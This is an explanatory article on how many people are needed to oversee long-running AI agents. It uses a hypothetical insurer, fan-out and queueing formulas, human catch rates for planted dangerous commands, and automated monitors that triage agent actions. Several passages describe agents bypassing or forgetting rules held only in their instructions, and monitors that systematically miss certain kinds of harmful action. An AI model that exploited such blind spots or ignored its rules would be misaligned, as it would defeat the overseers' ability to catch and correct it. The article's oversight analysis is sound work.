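# Human overseers for long-running AI systems: staffing ratios and named responsibility

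## What does it mean to assign people to oversee a long-running AI system?

Overseeing an AI agent means watching it, correcting it, stopping it and answering for what it does. An overseer is anyone whose job includes any of these tasks. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions on its own, over many steps, towards a goal, using tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems. A chatbot returns an answer and waits for the next question, whereas an agent settling an insurance claim can look up the policy, write to the customer for a missing receipt, wait for the reply and then pay. A long-running deployment is an AI system that an organisation leaves working for days, weeks or longer, past any one person's shift.

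There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, acknowledges this in a study of how people use agents, as does the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, doesn't settle the definition, but its website lists four criteria for including a product: the system works with minimal human oversight, pursues a goal through at least three tool calls of its own, has write access to something outside itself, and can handle loosely worded instructions. Write access matters most for staffing because an agent that can write to the payment system may send money to the wrong person, while one that can only read a claims file may misreport it.

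A hypothetical insurer runs 40 claims-handling agents day and night. Each agent reads incoming claims for dented cars and flooded kitchens, checks them against the policy, asks the customer for any missing information, and pays valid claims up to a limit. Claims stay open for weeks because garages and customers are slow. Any organisation in this position has to decide how many people it needs to oversee the agents, and name the person who is responsible for what the agents do.

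### What changes after the first shift

A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an overseer is absent for about three-quarters of the time that the agents are running. Whoever arrives at six in the morning has to use a log to judge decisions that began during someone else's shift. Handovers in hospitals and control rooms are different because a colleague coming off the night shift can explain what she did and why. An agent can summarize its own work, but somebody has to check that summary too.

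Published figures on how long agents can work don't always measure running time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* repeats a finding by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it, and the model may finish much sooner, so an employer can't infer much from the figure about how an agent behaves after running continuously for three weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a more relevant project, in which nine agents worked in parallel for more than 800 cumulative hours. If they shared the time equally, each ran for about 89 hours, or well over three days.

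Over such long periods, an agent can stray from its task. IMDA's list of planning failures includes plans that contradict what the user wanted and plans that drift from earlier ones. IMDA also warns that a mistake in one step can grow in later steps, as when an invented stock figure leads to a series of wrong orders. Suppose the insurer's written instructions require a second repair estimate for expensive claims. After three weeks of messages from an impatient customer, the agent may no longer apply the rule. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, IMDA advises organisations to enforce human approval in the surrounding system where they can, since an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its instructions. For example, a payment system can refuse large transfers without a person's code, however long the agent has been running.

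Agents also start other agents. In one common design, a coordinating agent calls specialist agents as tools. In another, which engineers call a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. The insurer's claims agent might start one sub-agent to read a garage invoice and another to check for fraud, and both may finish before any person knows they existed. IMDA uses the term "agent sprawl" for the uncontrolled multiplication of agents without central management.

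Staff turnover is another problem. The claims manager who set the payment limit in March takes another job in September, and the agents go on paying under her limit, perhaps with her credentials. She also takes with her what she knew about the assumptions behind the arrangement. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) shows why such assumptions matter, using the example of a self-driving car. Its designers assume that somebody aboard can take over if rain blinds the sensors. That assumption fails when an operator later uses the car to transport children, even though nobody has modified the car.

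### Approving, watching, repairing and answering

In ordinary use, "oversight" covers four kinds of work, so a plan that mentions only "a human overseer" does not specify which of these anyone will do.

With a human in the loop, a person approves actions before they happen. For example, an adjuster at the insurer reviews each large payment and releases or refuses it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without asking, while a person follows what it does and can intervene. The monitor is the person on duty who watches running systems and reviews their alerts and requests. When the monitor sees something she cannot settle from her desk, such as forty payments to one bank account, she escalates it to a responder, who investigates and fixes the problem. That may mean recovering money, correcting records and finding out why the agent paid. The accountable owner is the one named person who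 answers for a system and has authority to change or stop it.

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent asks for approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it asks only at critical points or after failures, for example before making a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, it never asks, though somebody may audit its actions afterwards. If nobody monitors the agent before the audit, then strictly no human is in the loop or on it.

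A single deployment can use several of these arrangements at once. Dayos, a Singapore automation company whose case IMDA reports, has an agent that reads every internal IT request. Dayos sorted the types of request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not act on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. No single staffing ratio describes this oversight, because an auditor who samples old tickets can cover far more of them than an engineer who must understand each repair before it runs.

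People seem to move from approving agents' actions to watching them as they gain experience. Experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on Anthropic's study. This habit may not transfer to other kinds of work, because close to half of the agent activity in the study was software engineering, and a programmer who can rerun a test has less to worry about than an insurance adjuster who has already paid a claim.

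An approval step also doesn't guarantee that anyone is exercising judgement. The adjuster may come to decide by reflex because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, especially after it has been reliable. The system's design can also undermine judgement. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person as a formality but were not built to respect that person's judgement.

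### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood instead distinguish control from oversight by timing and level. Control, in their terms, takes place before or during operation and is part of running the system. It aims to prevent failures through measures such as programmed limits, a sandbox that keeps the agent away from live data, or a person who must approve. Oversight takes place after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to prevent the next one. They call both together "supervision", and they borrow part of the distinction from research on company boards, where control means the capacity to start, constrain or end an action and oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself.

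On this scheme, a human in the loop is a form of control and a human on the loop is a form of active oversight. The two overlap because active oversight also happens in real time. Manheim and Homewood acknowledge this when they note that oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering a control. So if the insurer's night monitor can see all 40 agents but cannot suspend a payment, she cannot prevent failures and can only collect evidence for review in the morning.

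Even with a stop button, an overseer must notice a failure, understand it and act before the harm is done. Some systems are too fast for this, such as a car's fuel injection, which no person can supervise as it happens. Others are too opaque. Manheim and Homewood cite code changes written by language models, whose effects the developers themselves often miss. Claims handling is slower and easier to understand. A bank can sometimes reverse a bad transfer a day later, so catching an error late still has value.

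For cases where no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates:

coverage × detection × remediation

Suppose the insurer's staff review one payment in ten, catch 80% of the wrong payments they review, and recover the money in half of those cases. The insurer then corrects 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4% of its wrong payments. Doubling the number of reviewers would double coverage and raise this to 8%, provided the new reviewers were as good as the old. Holding each payment for a day would also raise it to 8%, without hiring anyone, if the delay let the insurer recover the money in every case it caught. The number of overseers affects the result mainly through coverage, which is one reason to distrust headcount as a measure of safety.

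Manheim and Homewood treat accountability as separate from both control and oversight, neither of which determines who is accountable for a failure. In their view, good oversight can make it possible to hold a person accountable but does not guarantee it.

### What a staffing ratio counts

A staffing ratio is the number of overseers divided by the number of systems or people they oversee, written 1:10 for one overseer to ten. It is undefined until someone decides what to count as one unit. Suppose the insurer has one monitor on duty at night. Its 40 agents are all copies of one model, a trained system rented from a developer, and they serve two use cases, motor and household claims. Each copy has 25 claims open. Each claim is a separate session, meaning a piece of work with its own record, and each session has two sub-agents.

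| Unit | Number at the insurer | Ratio with one monitor on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1:1 |
| Use case | 2 | 1:2 |
| Running copy | 40 | 1:40 |
| Session (one open claim) | 1,000 | 1:1,000 |
| Sub-agent | 2,000 | 1:2,000 |

Every row describes the same woman at the same desk, but an insurer that wants to look careful could publish the first ratio, while a vendor selling labour savings would prefer the fourth. Robotics research uses a related measure called fan-out, which estimates how many machines one person can keep working at once. It has the same problem when the "machine" is software that can copy itself.

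The sensible unit for a staffing ratio depends on the overseer's job. A monitor's workload rises with alerts and requests, which probably depend more on the number of open claims than on the number of AI copies. A responder who corrects a faulty instruction fixes it for every copy that uses it. An owner is responsible for a purpose and its limits, which suggests counting by use case.

The number of overseers in the ratio also depends on a choice about whom to count. Manheim and Homewood use the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. A manager can describe it as a machine and a person overseeing it, or as one system with a human in the loop. They regard this as a management decision about documentation, though one with practical effects. At the insurer, this choice determines whether the adjusters who approve large payments count as overseers of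 the claims system or as part of it.

At the largest deployments, whether a staffing ratio is feasible depends on whether it counts agents or decisions. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on the main platform its staff use for research and engineering, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the platform as the company's most-used. The number of agents started over the month may be much higher. At the insurer's 1:40 ratio, watching 30,000 agents would take 750 monitors on duty. Anthropic also counted more than a billion agent decisions that month. If the two figures cover the same agents, that is over a thousand decisions a day per running agent, and no workforce could approve them one by one.

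Those 750 people are only the number needed on duty at any one time. The on-duty ratio counts overseers at work at a given time, while the payroll ratio counts everyone employed to keep those posts filled. One post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people at 40 hours each. If leave, illness and training take 15% of their paid time, the number rises to about five. So the insurer with one monitor on duty has an on-duty ratio of 1:40 and a payroll ratio of 1:8, not counting responders. Two organisations with identical staffing will appear to differ fivefold if one quotes its on-duty ratio and the other its payroll ratio.

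A caseload is usually the number of people or systems assigned to one worker at a time, but the five monitors have a shared caseload, in which the whole team looks after every case. At every change of shift, one monitor hands the 1,000 open claims to the next.

The insurer's second question is who, by name, is responsible for the agents. Five people can share a post, but this has to be one person, who remains responsible even while asleep. The head of claims wanted the agents, a product manager wrote their instructions, and an outside developer supplied the model. IMDA warns that involving so many people diffuses accountability, and some laws now require an organisation to name someone. It also matters what unit each named person is responsible for. The insurer could name one owner for the model, one for each use case or one for each of the 40 copies. If it required a name on every claim,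 the monitor on duty would be responsible for a thousand decisions, most of which she never saw.

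## How many AI agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers studied this question for years before companies began running software agents unattended. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports that in simulations by these researchers, one person controlled one to 12 drones, or one to eight ground vehicles. That range is too wide to use for staffing a night shift. To narrow it, a planner needs to know how long each machine works acceptably on its own and how long a person takes to correct it.

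### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from a robot that does worse the longer its user ignores it. Their example travels in whatever compass direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The user decides the lowest level of progress she will accept, and the neglect time (NT) is how long the robot stays above that level without attention. NT depends on the job as well as the robot, because the same robot doesn't get as far in a denser wood. At the insurer, a claims agent could presumably be left alone longer when handling claims for dented bumpers than when handling disputed flood claims.

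Interaction time (IT) is how long a person takes to bring the machine back up to standard, including working out what is wrong, deciding what to do and giving the instruction. Olsen and Goodrich prefer to speak of interaction effort, because most of the work is mental and an observer can't tell whether someone looking at a screen is thinking about the robot or daydreaming.

Each robot takes up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of one person's time. The number of robots that would fill all of her time is the inverse of that fraction, and this is the fan-out:

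fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each of the insurer's agents works acceptably for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of the monitor's time. She can run 27/3 + 1 = 10 agents, with nine working while she deals with the tenth. The insurer's 40 agents would then need four monitors on duty instead of one. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five employees, so four posts would take about 20.

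Later work built on the same two quantities. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect tolerance to work out how much time a robot leaves its user for running other robots. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured fan-out and used the equation to calculate interaction effort, which nobody can observe directly.

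A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next tree. The insurer could likewise run its agents at half speed and assign twice as many to each monitor without getting more work done. Interaction time also grows with the number of machines, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. If keeping track of many agents raises the monitor's time per intervention to 5 minutes, the formula gives 27/5 + 1 = 6.4 agents instead of 10.

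### Waiting for attention

Ten agents fit only if they take turns perfectly, with one needing help every 3 minutes and never two at once. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time (WT), which a machine spends needing attention and not getting any:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If the insurer's agents wait 3 minutes on average, the formula gives 27/(3 + 3) + 1 = 5.5, so each monitor can supervise five agents. The insurer then needs eight monitors on duty and about 40 on the payroll, which is one employee per agent.

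This way of counting is cautious because it includes the time an agent waits in the queue, which uses none of the monitor's time since she is busy with another agent. Cummings and Mitchell count the wait because the waiting machine is performing below standard, which can be dangerous for a drone on a military mission. They offer the result as an upper limit on how many machines a person could control, not as a forecast. For the insurer, how much a wait matters depends on what the agent does in the meantime. If it holds the payment, a customer gets her money 3 minutes later, but 3 minutes may be far too long if it keeps making payments.

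The wait also depends on how many agents the monitor has, so a planner can't fix it in advance. A standard queueing model gives a rough idea. The table below assumes that each agent needs help at random moments, after 27 minutes of work on average, and that interventions average 3 minutes but vary in length. (In the model's terms, both times follow an exponential distribution.)

| Agents | Share of time the monitor is busy | Average wait | Fan-out with that wait |
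|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 1.6 minutes | 6.9 |
| 6 | 56% | 2.2 minutes | 6.2 |
| 7 | 64% | 2.9 minutes | 5.6 |
| 8 | 71% | 3.8 minutes | 5.0 |
| 10 | 83% | 6.1 minutes | 4.0 |

By this calculation, one monitor can supervise at most six agents. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, a monitor passes that threshold at eight agents.

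Real requests come in bunches, which causes longer waits than random arrivals do. Suppose the payment system goes down and all ten agents request help within the same minute. The monitor spends 3 minutes on each in turn, so the last agent waits 27 minutes and the average wait is 13.5. Putting that average into the formula gives a fan-out of 2.6. A hailstorm that dents every car in one town would have a similar effect. Cummings and Mitchell assume that the machines are independent, but the insurer's 40 agents are not, since they are all copies of one model. A form that one agent can't handle will probably cause the rest to need help on the same morning.

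False alarms take up time too. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) objects that the usual model assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next and never responds to a false alarm. If every real problem at the insurer comes with one false alarm that takes a minute to dismiss, the monitor spends 4 minutes per problem instead of 3, and she can supervise only seven agents instead of ten, even if no problems have to wait.

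### Problems that nobody has noticed

So far the monitor has always known which agent needed her. Cummings and Mitchell tested what happens when she may not know, using 12 people, nine of whom had some experience as pilots. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences and had to change the drones' plans when unexpected events required it. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 such events and one with 13.

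The software gave participants different amounts of help. Three people had a plain table of times and targets, three saw the same information on a graphic timeline, and three had the timeline and the computer's recommendations for avoiding busy periods. For the remaining three, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

The wait averaged 35 seconds when two drones needed help at once and the participant went straight from one to the other, but 264 seconds when the participant hadn't noticed that a drone needed help. Some people forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target, while others let one fly into a danger zone. In the harder session, these unnoticed problems accounted for 72% of the total waiting time. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36% for participants whose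 computer did the firing and by as much as 67% for those using other versions of the software.

The recommendations seem to have done harm. People who had them struggled to supervise four drones. They became absorbed in clearing up busy periods the computer predicted for later, and in the harder session they lost track of what the drones were doing at the time.

Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is shaky, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge. Everyone also had exactly four drones, so the capacity figures are calculated rather than observed. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the times in seconds don't carry over to a claims office. The gap between 35 and 264 is still large enough to suggest that an insurer worried about its night shift should spend less effort on shortening the queue than on making sure the monitor sees which agents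 belong in it.

### Errors that look like progress

Cummings and Mitchell could tell when a drone needed help because they had designed the mission, but nobody has planned the insurer's week in that way. An agent that pays a forged garage invoice carries on to the next claim, and anyone timing it would conclude that it is working well. Olsen and Goodrich saw the same problem in robots. A robot can move toward its target at full speed while driving into a dead end, so it appears effective while making negative progress. If nobody can see the error, the measured neglect time is too long, and the fan-out calculated from it is too high. The formula estimates how many agents a person can keep busy, but not how many of their mistakes she will catch.

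People are poor at catching rare mistakes, and they tend to catch fewer as the hours pass, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Giving an overseer fewer machines doesn't necessarily help. Cummings and Mitchell note that awareness of a situation drops when there is too much to do, and can also drop from boredom and complacency when there is too little. Automation bias also affects the requests the overseer does read.

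In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic describes testing how often people refuse a bad request from Claude Code, its programming agent, which used to ask permission by default before running a command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced one ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it, and the catch rate was even lower in longer sessions.

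Anthropic has an interest in this result, which it published to explain why it was replacing human approval, as the default, with software that vets each command and that caught 89% of the dangerous ones. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a programmer protecting her employer's database might read more carefully. But the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas a forged invoice may look exactly like a real one. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for any particular workplace, though it does rule out assuming that a person who approves each action has checked it.

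The rarity of errors makes the problem worse. Suppose the monitor has ten agents and each sends her a request every half hour, so she decides on 160 in an eight-hour shift. If one request in 500 is wrong, she sees a bad one about every three shifts. If she catches 13.6% of those, she works for more than a month between catches. She therefore gets almost no practice at catching errors, which is the whole purpose of her job, and in an ordinary week she gets no sign that she has missed any.

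Her approval rate won't reveal it either. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue may well explain the 97%, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it. If only one request in 500 is bad, a perfectly attentive monitor approves 99.8%. The planted command is better evidence because the experimenters knew the right answer.

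The same caution applies to reports that agents need less attention than before. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If the insurer treated a similar change as a ninefold rise in neglect time, from 27 minutes to 243, the fan-out formula would imply that one monitor could supervise 82 agents, even though she would be no better at spotting a forged invoice. The time between an agent's requests counts as neglect time only if the agent's work during it was acceptable, and somebody has to check a sample of that work to find out.

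### What experienced users do

The shift from approving actions to interrupting them is gradual and far from complete. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. New users interrupt about 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and experienced users interrupt about 9%.

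Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The data are consistent with that interpretation but don't establish it. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or to correct it (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody knows how many interruptions should have happened but didn't. The logs also come from one company's product, and Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories.

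Some of the growth in neglect time is probably real. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A monitor whose agents all have hard cases will therefore get questions more often, and each will take her longer to answer.

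Most stretches of work are also short. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, though the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, nearly double the figure three months earlier. A programmer whose agents run for 45 seconds and who needs 15 seconds to read each result and reply could keep 45/15 + 1 = 4 agents going. If the agents run for 45 minutes and each reply takes 5 minutes, she could keep ten going. Practitioners often give figures of between four and ten agents per person, and both ends of that range could reflect honest experience. But these figures are anecdotal, and someone who feels in command of ten agents can't count the errors she didn't notice.

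### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

The calculations above treat the monitor's ability as fixed, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less its operator practises the work, and the less prepared she is on the rare occasions when she has to take over. An adjuster who spends two years approving an agent's decisions assesses few claims herself. New staff may never learn to assess a claim at all.

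Mitchell and colleagues describe further difficulties specific to agents. The overseer is often also the user, who has to judge the work's safety while wanting it finished. An agent also produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, have treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, or assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests.

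Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human approval. If tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries, which make the next reviewer even less careful. This hypothesis combines several known effects, but nobody has shown the loop happening in a deployed agent.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper. Much of its evidence on declining skill comes from other kinds of automation, from chatbot users, and from programmers' accounts of their own boredom. The paper answers three objections.

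One objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan of many steps is already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The tools do differ, but that doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Experienced Claude Code users appear to have adapted by interrupting more, but nobody has tested whether they now catch more errors, so the objection remains open.

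Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that clearer explanations and fuller logs will solve the problem. But they worry that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom read them closely, and that a persuasive one may increase trust in a bad decision. No screen design will help a reviewer who has been approving requests for six hours without a break or who never learned the work. The drone experiment supports them on this point, since the participants with the most advice on screen were among those who lost track of their drones.

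The last objection is that well-aligned models, which reliably do what people intend, will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability and that current rules require oversight anyway. They also doubt that training on human preferences can produce it, because people tend to prefer agreeable and confident answers even when these discourage scrutiny. Their reply is convincing for today's deployments, but it can't settle how much oversight a future model will need.

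Many of the proposed remedies slow each decision or take people away from monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, answer a short question before approving something important, take enforced breaks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. These measures may well improve judgement, but they reduce the fan-out. If a question before each approval adds 1 minute to the insurer's 3, the basic formula gives 7.75 agents instead of 10. If the monitor also spends one day a week assessing claims by hand, the insurer needs a quarter more staff to cover the same posts. Batch review tends to increase the fan-out, because the person judges all the related changes together after the agent finishes a whole unit of work.

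Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output, much as Anthropic did, and checking whether the overseer catches them. This would provide the missing measurement and help managers adjust shifts. For example, a manager who sees the catch rate fall in the fifth hour can shorten the shift. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may be tempted to use the data in performance reviews.

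### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A reviewer doesn't have to check every answer if the agent can flag the unreliable ones. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much work this saves. READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, is a method for finding the least human review that makes an agent reliable enough for a given job. Most of its developers work at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems.

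In their test, an agent reads a patient's hospital record and answers an audit question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and states its confidence as a percentage. Answers above a chosen threshold go through, and the rest go to a human reviewer. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases, used half the cases to choose each system's threshold and kept the other half to see whether the choice held up. The reliability of agent and reviewers together is

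R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases that go through without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of the reviewed cases that end up right.

Without human review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. If each review took 15 minutes, a hospital group with 1,000 such audits a day would need 98 hours of reviewing a day with GPT-5.4 and 74 with Sonnet 5. That is a difference of three full-time people, which could not have been predicted from the models' accuracy alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and the only workable threshold sent every case to a person.

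This kind of sorting also eases the problem of rare errors. The insurer's monitor has almost no reason to look closely, because only one request in 500 is bad. If Sonnet 5's figures are typical, roughly half of the cases that reach a reviewer after sorting are wrong, so she has good reason to check them carefully.

The weak point is h. READY allows an organisation to measure how often its reviewers get a case right, but in this study no clinicians reviewed the cases, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed a success rate of 90%. Their estimate for Sonnet 5 then works out as follows:

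0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9 = 0.856

The result is well above 76% partly because they built in a safety margin. If reviewers were right only half the time, the total would be about 74%, hardly better than the agent alone, even though the hospital would be paying for 74 hours of reviewing a day. Because reviewers are assumed to be right 90% of the time, no arrangement in the study could exceed 90%, however many people the hospital hired.

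Chatrath and colleagues calculate the share of cases reviewers must get right for each model to meet the target: 68% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna. An employer that has tested its own reviewers can compare their scores with these thresholds. Anthropic's 13.6% figure can't replace such a test, because refusing a planted command during a coding session is a different task from re-examining a doubtful kidney case. Both results show that a reviewer's success rate has to be measured.

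### Measuring the number instead of choosing it

Microsoft's 2025 Work Trend Index, a report on how office work is changing, uses the term "human-agent ratio". The ratio depends on the work and the monitor, so a manager can't set it as freely as the term might suggest. The insurer's ratio of 1:10 follows from a 27-minute neglect time and a 3-minute intervention, and it assumes that requests never queue and the monitor notices everything. If the claims become harder or the requests begin to arrive together, supervision gets worse at the same ratio, and the staffing plan won't show it.

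Olsen and Goodrich describe measuring fan-out directly by giving people more and more machines and recording how well the whole task goes each time. Performance rises at first, then levels off once the person has no attention left to give. The method is expensive because it takes many trials. For software agents, it would need to count errors caught as well as work finished, because 20 agents can process many claims even when no one supervises them. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor the READY study by Chatrath and colleagues measured fan-out this way. Anthropic planted errors but didn't compare different numbers of agents per person. The READY study varied how many cases went to review but assumed how well the reviewers would do.

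The insurer could run a small version itself. It could give its monitors five agents on some nights and 10 or 20 on others, and plant a few forged invoices each night in a test account that can't pay out. If the monitors catch eight in ten forgeries with five agents and three in ten with 20, the insurer can compare the wages it would save by assigning 20 with the cost of the extra forged invoices it would pay.

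## Can automated monitoring let fewer people oversee more agents?

An organisation with more agents than its staff can watch usually uses software to do most of the monitoring. An automated monitor, often another AI model, checks every action the agents take, and people review only the actions it flags. In the hospital study, the agent's own confidence determined which answers a person would review. An automated monitor doesn't rely on that confidence, so it can also flag an agent that is confident but wrong, or one that is knowingly breaking its rules.

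### The triage calculation

Suppose an organisation runs 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic had on its main internal platform in August, and each takes 100 actions an hour. (The rates here are illustrative, and 100 actions an hour is roughly double what Anthropic's figures suggest.) If someone spent 3 minutes reviewing each of the 3 million actions taken every hour, the organisation would need 150,000 people on duty, or five for every agent.

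Now suppose the software flags 0.1% of actions, which leaves 3,000 an hour for people to review:

people on duty = agents × actions per hour × flag rate × minutes per flag / 60

30,000 × 100 × 0.001 × 3 / 60 = 150

The on-duty ratio is 1:200, which assumes reviewers are busy all the time. Operators in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite did worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping reviewers busy only 70% of the time takes 150/0.7, or about 214 people, which makes the ratio 1:140.

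Suppose also that 1 action in 100,000 is harmful, so the agents take 30 harmful actions an hour, and that the software flags 90% of them. Then 27 of the 3,000 flags mark harmful actions, and 3 harmful actions an hour go unreviewed. A more sensitive setting would flag more harmful actions and many more harmless ones. The catch rates in this table are guesses about how such software might behave at three settings.

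| Flag rate | Flags an hour | People on duty | On-duty ratio | Assumed catch rate | Harmful actions missed an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 300 | 15 | 1:2,000 | 60% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 150 | 1:200 | 90% | 3 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 1,500 | 1:20 | 97% | about 1 |

Going from 15 people to 150 catches nine more harmful actions an hour, with 15 extra hours of work for each. Going from 150 to 1,500 catches about two more, with roughly 640 extra hours for each. An insurer might pay two days' wages to stop a forged claim, but few claims are worth four months' wages. A company whose agents can break into other companies' computers may decide that stopping one harmful action is worth 640 hours of work.

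A published staffing ratio means little without the catch rate. An organisation can move from one overseer per 200 agents to one per 2,000 by making its monitoring software less sensitive. Staff will then receive fewer alerts, but four times as much harm will get through.

The insurer is too small to reach such ratios. Its 40 agents would take 4,000 actions an hour and produce four flags, which take 12 minutes to review. It still needs one monitor on duty, even overnight, and she would have little to review for most of each hour.

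Screening also replaces only part of her work, because she helps stuck agents as well as looking for bad payments. If each of the 30,000 agents needed 3 minutes of help after every 27 minutes of work, as the insurer's do, helping them would take at least 3,000 people, 20 times as many as are needed to review the flags. A ratio of 1:200 is possible only where agents rarely need help.

### Flags that people dismiss and actions they never see

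With 27 real flags in 3,000, a reviewer who handles 20 an hour sees a real one about every five and a half hours. That is far better than looking for one harmful action among 100,000. But she still dismisses about 110 false alarms for each real one, which makes her more likely to dismiss the real one too.

If an automated monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and reviewers recognise 80% of those flags as real, the organisation catches 72% of harmful actions. If reviewers recognise only 13.6%, the share of planted commands that Anthropic's testers refused, it catches about 12%. A better monitor can't make up for this, since even a perfect one would raise the total only to 13.6%.

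The 3 actions an hour that the software misses come to about 500 a week. How much they matter depends partly on whether the software misses them at random. Suppose a theft takes three harmful actions and the software has a 10% chance of missing each. If the misses are independent, it misses all three in only one theft in 1,000. If it misses all three together because it doesn't recognise certain kinds of theft, it misses one theft in ten, and it will keep missing thefts of those kinds. The software catches 90% of harmful actions on average in both cases, so an organisation can't tell from the average which case it is in.

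### The case for letting software watch

Researchers, officials and AI developers who met in Singapore in May 2026 produced ten principles for managing agents. The tenth, on human oversight, is based on the premise that people can't approve every action in a long chain, so they should make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. It includes AI-assisted oversight alongside approval in advance, live monitoring and batch review. It also allows people to give an agent more freedom once it has proved reliable.

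At the insurer, an adjuster might still approve every large payment while software screens the small ones and a colleague reviews closed claims in batches. The principle therefore supports adding automated monitoring to human decisions, but it doesn't show that monitoring can replace most of the people. A clean record also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has earned more freedom, because the software may have missed its mistakes. The insurer shouldn't relax its approvals until it has ruled that out.

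The best direct evidence for automated monitoring is still Anthropic's own test of Claude Code, in which software caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Software also applies the same standard in the eighth hour of monitoring as in the first.

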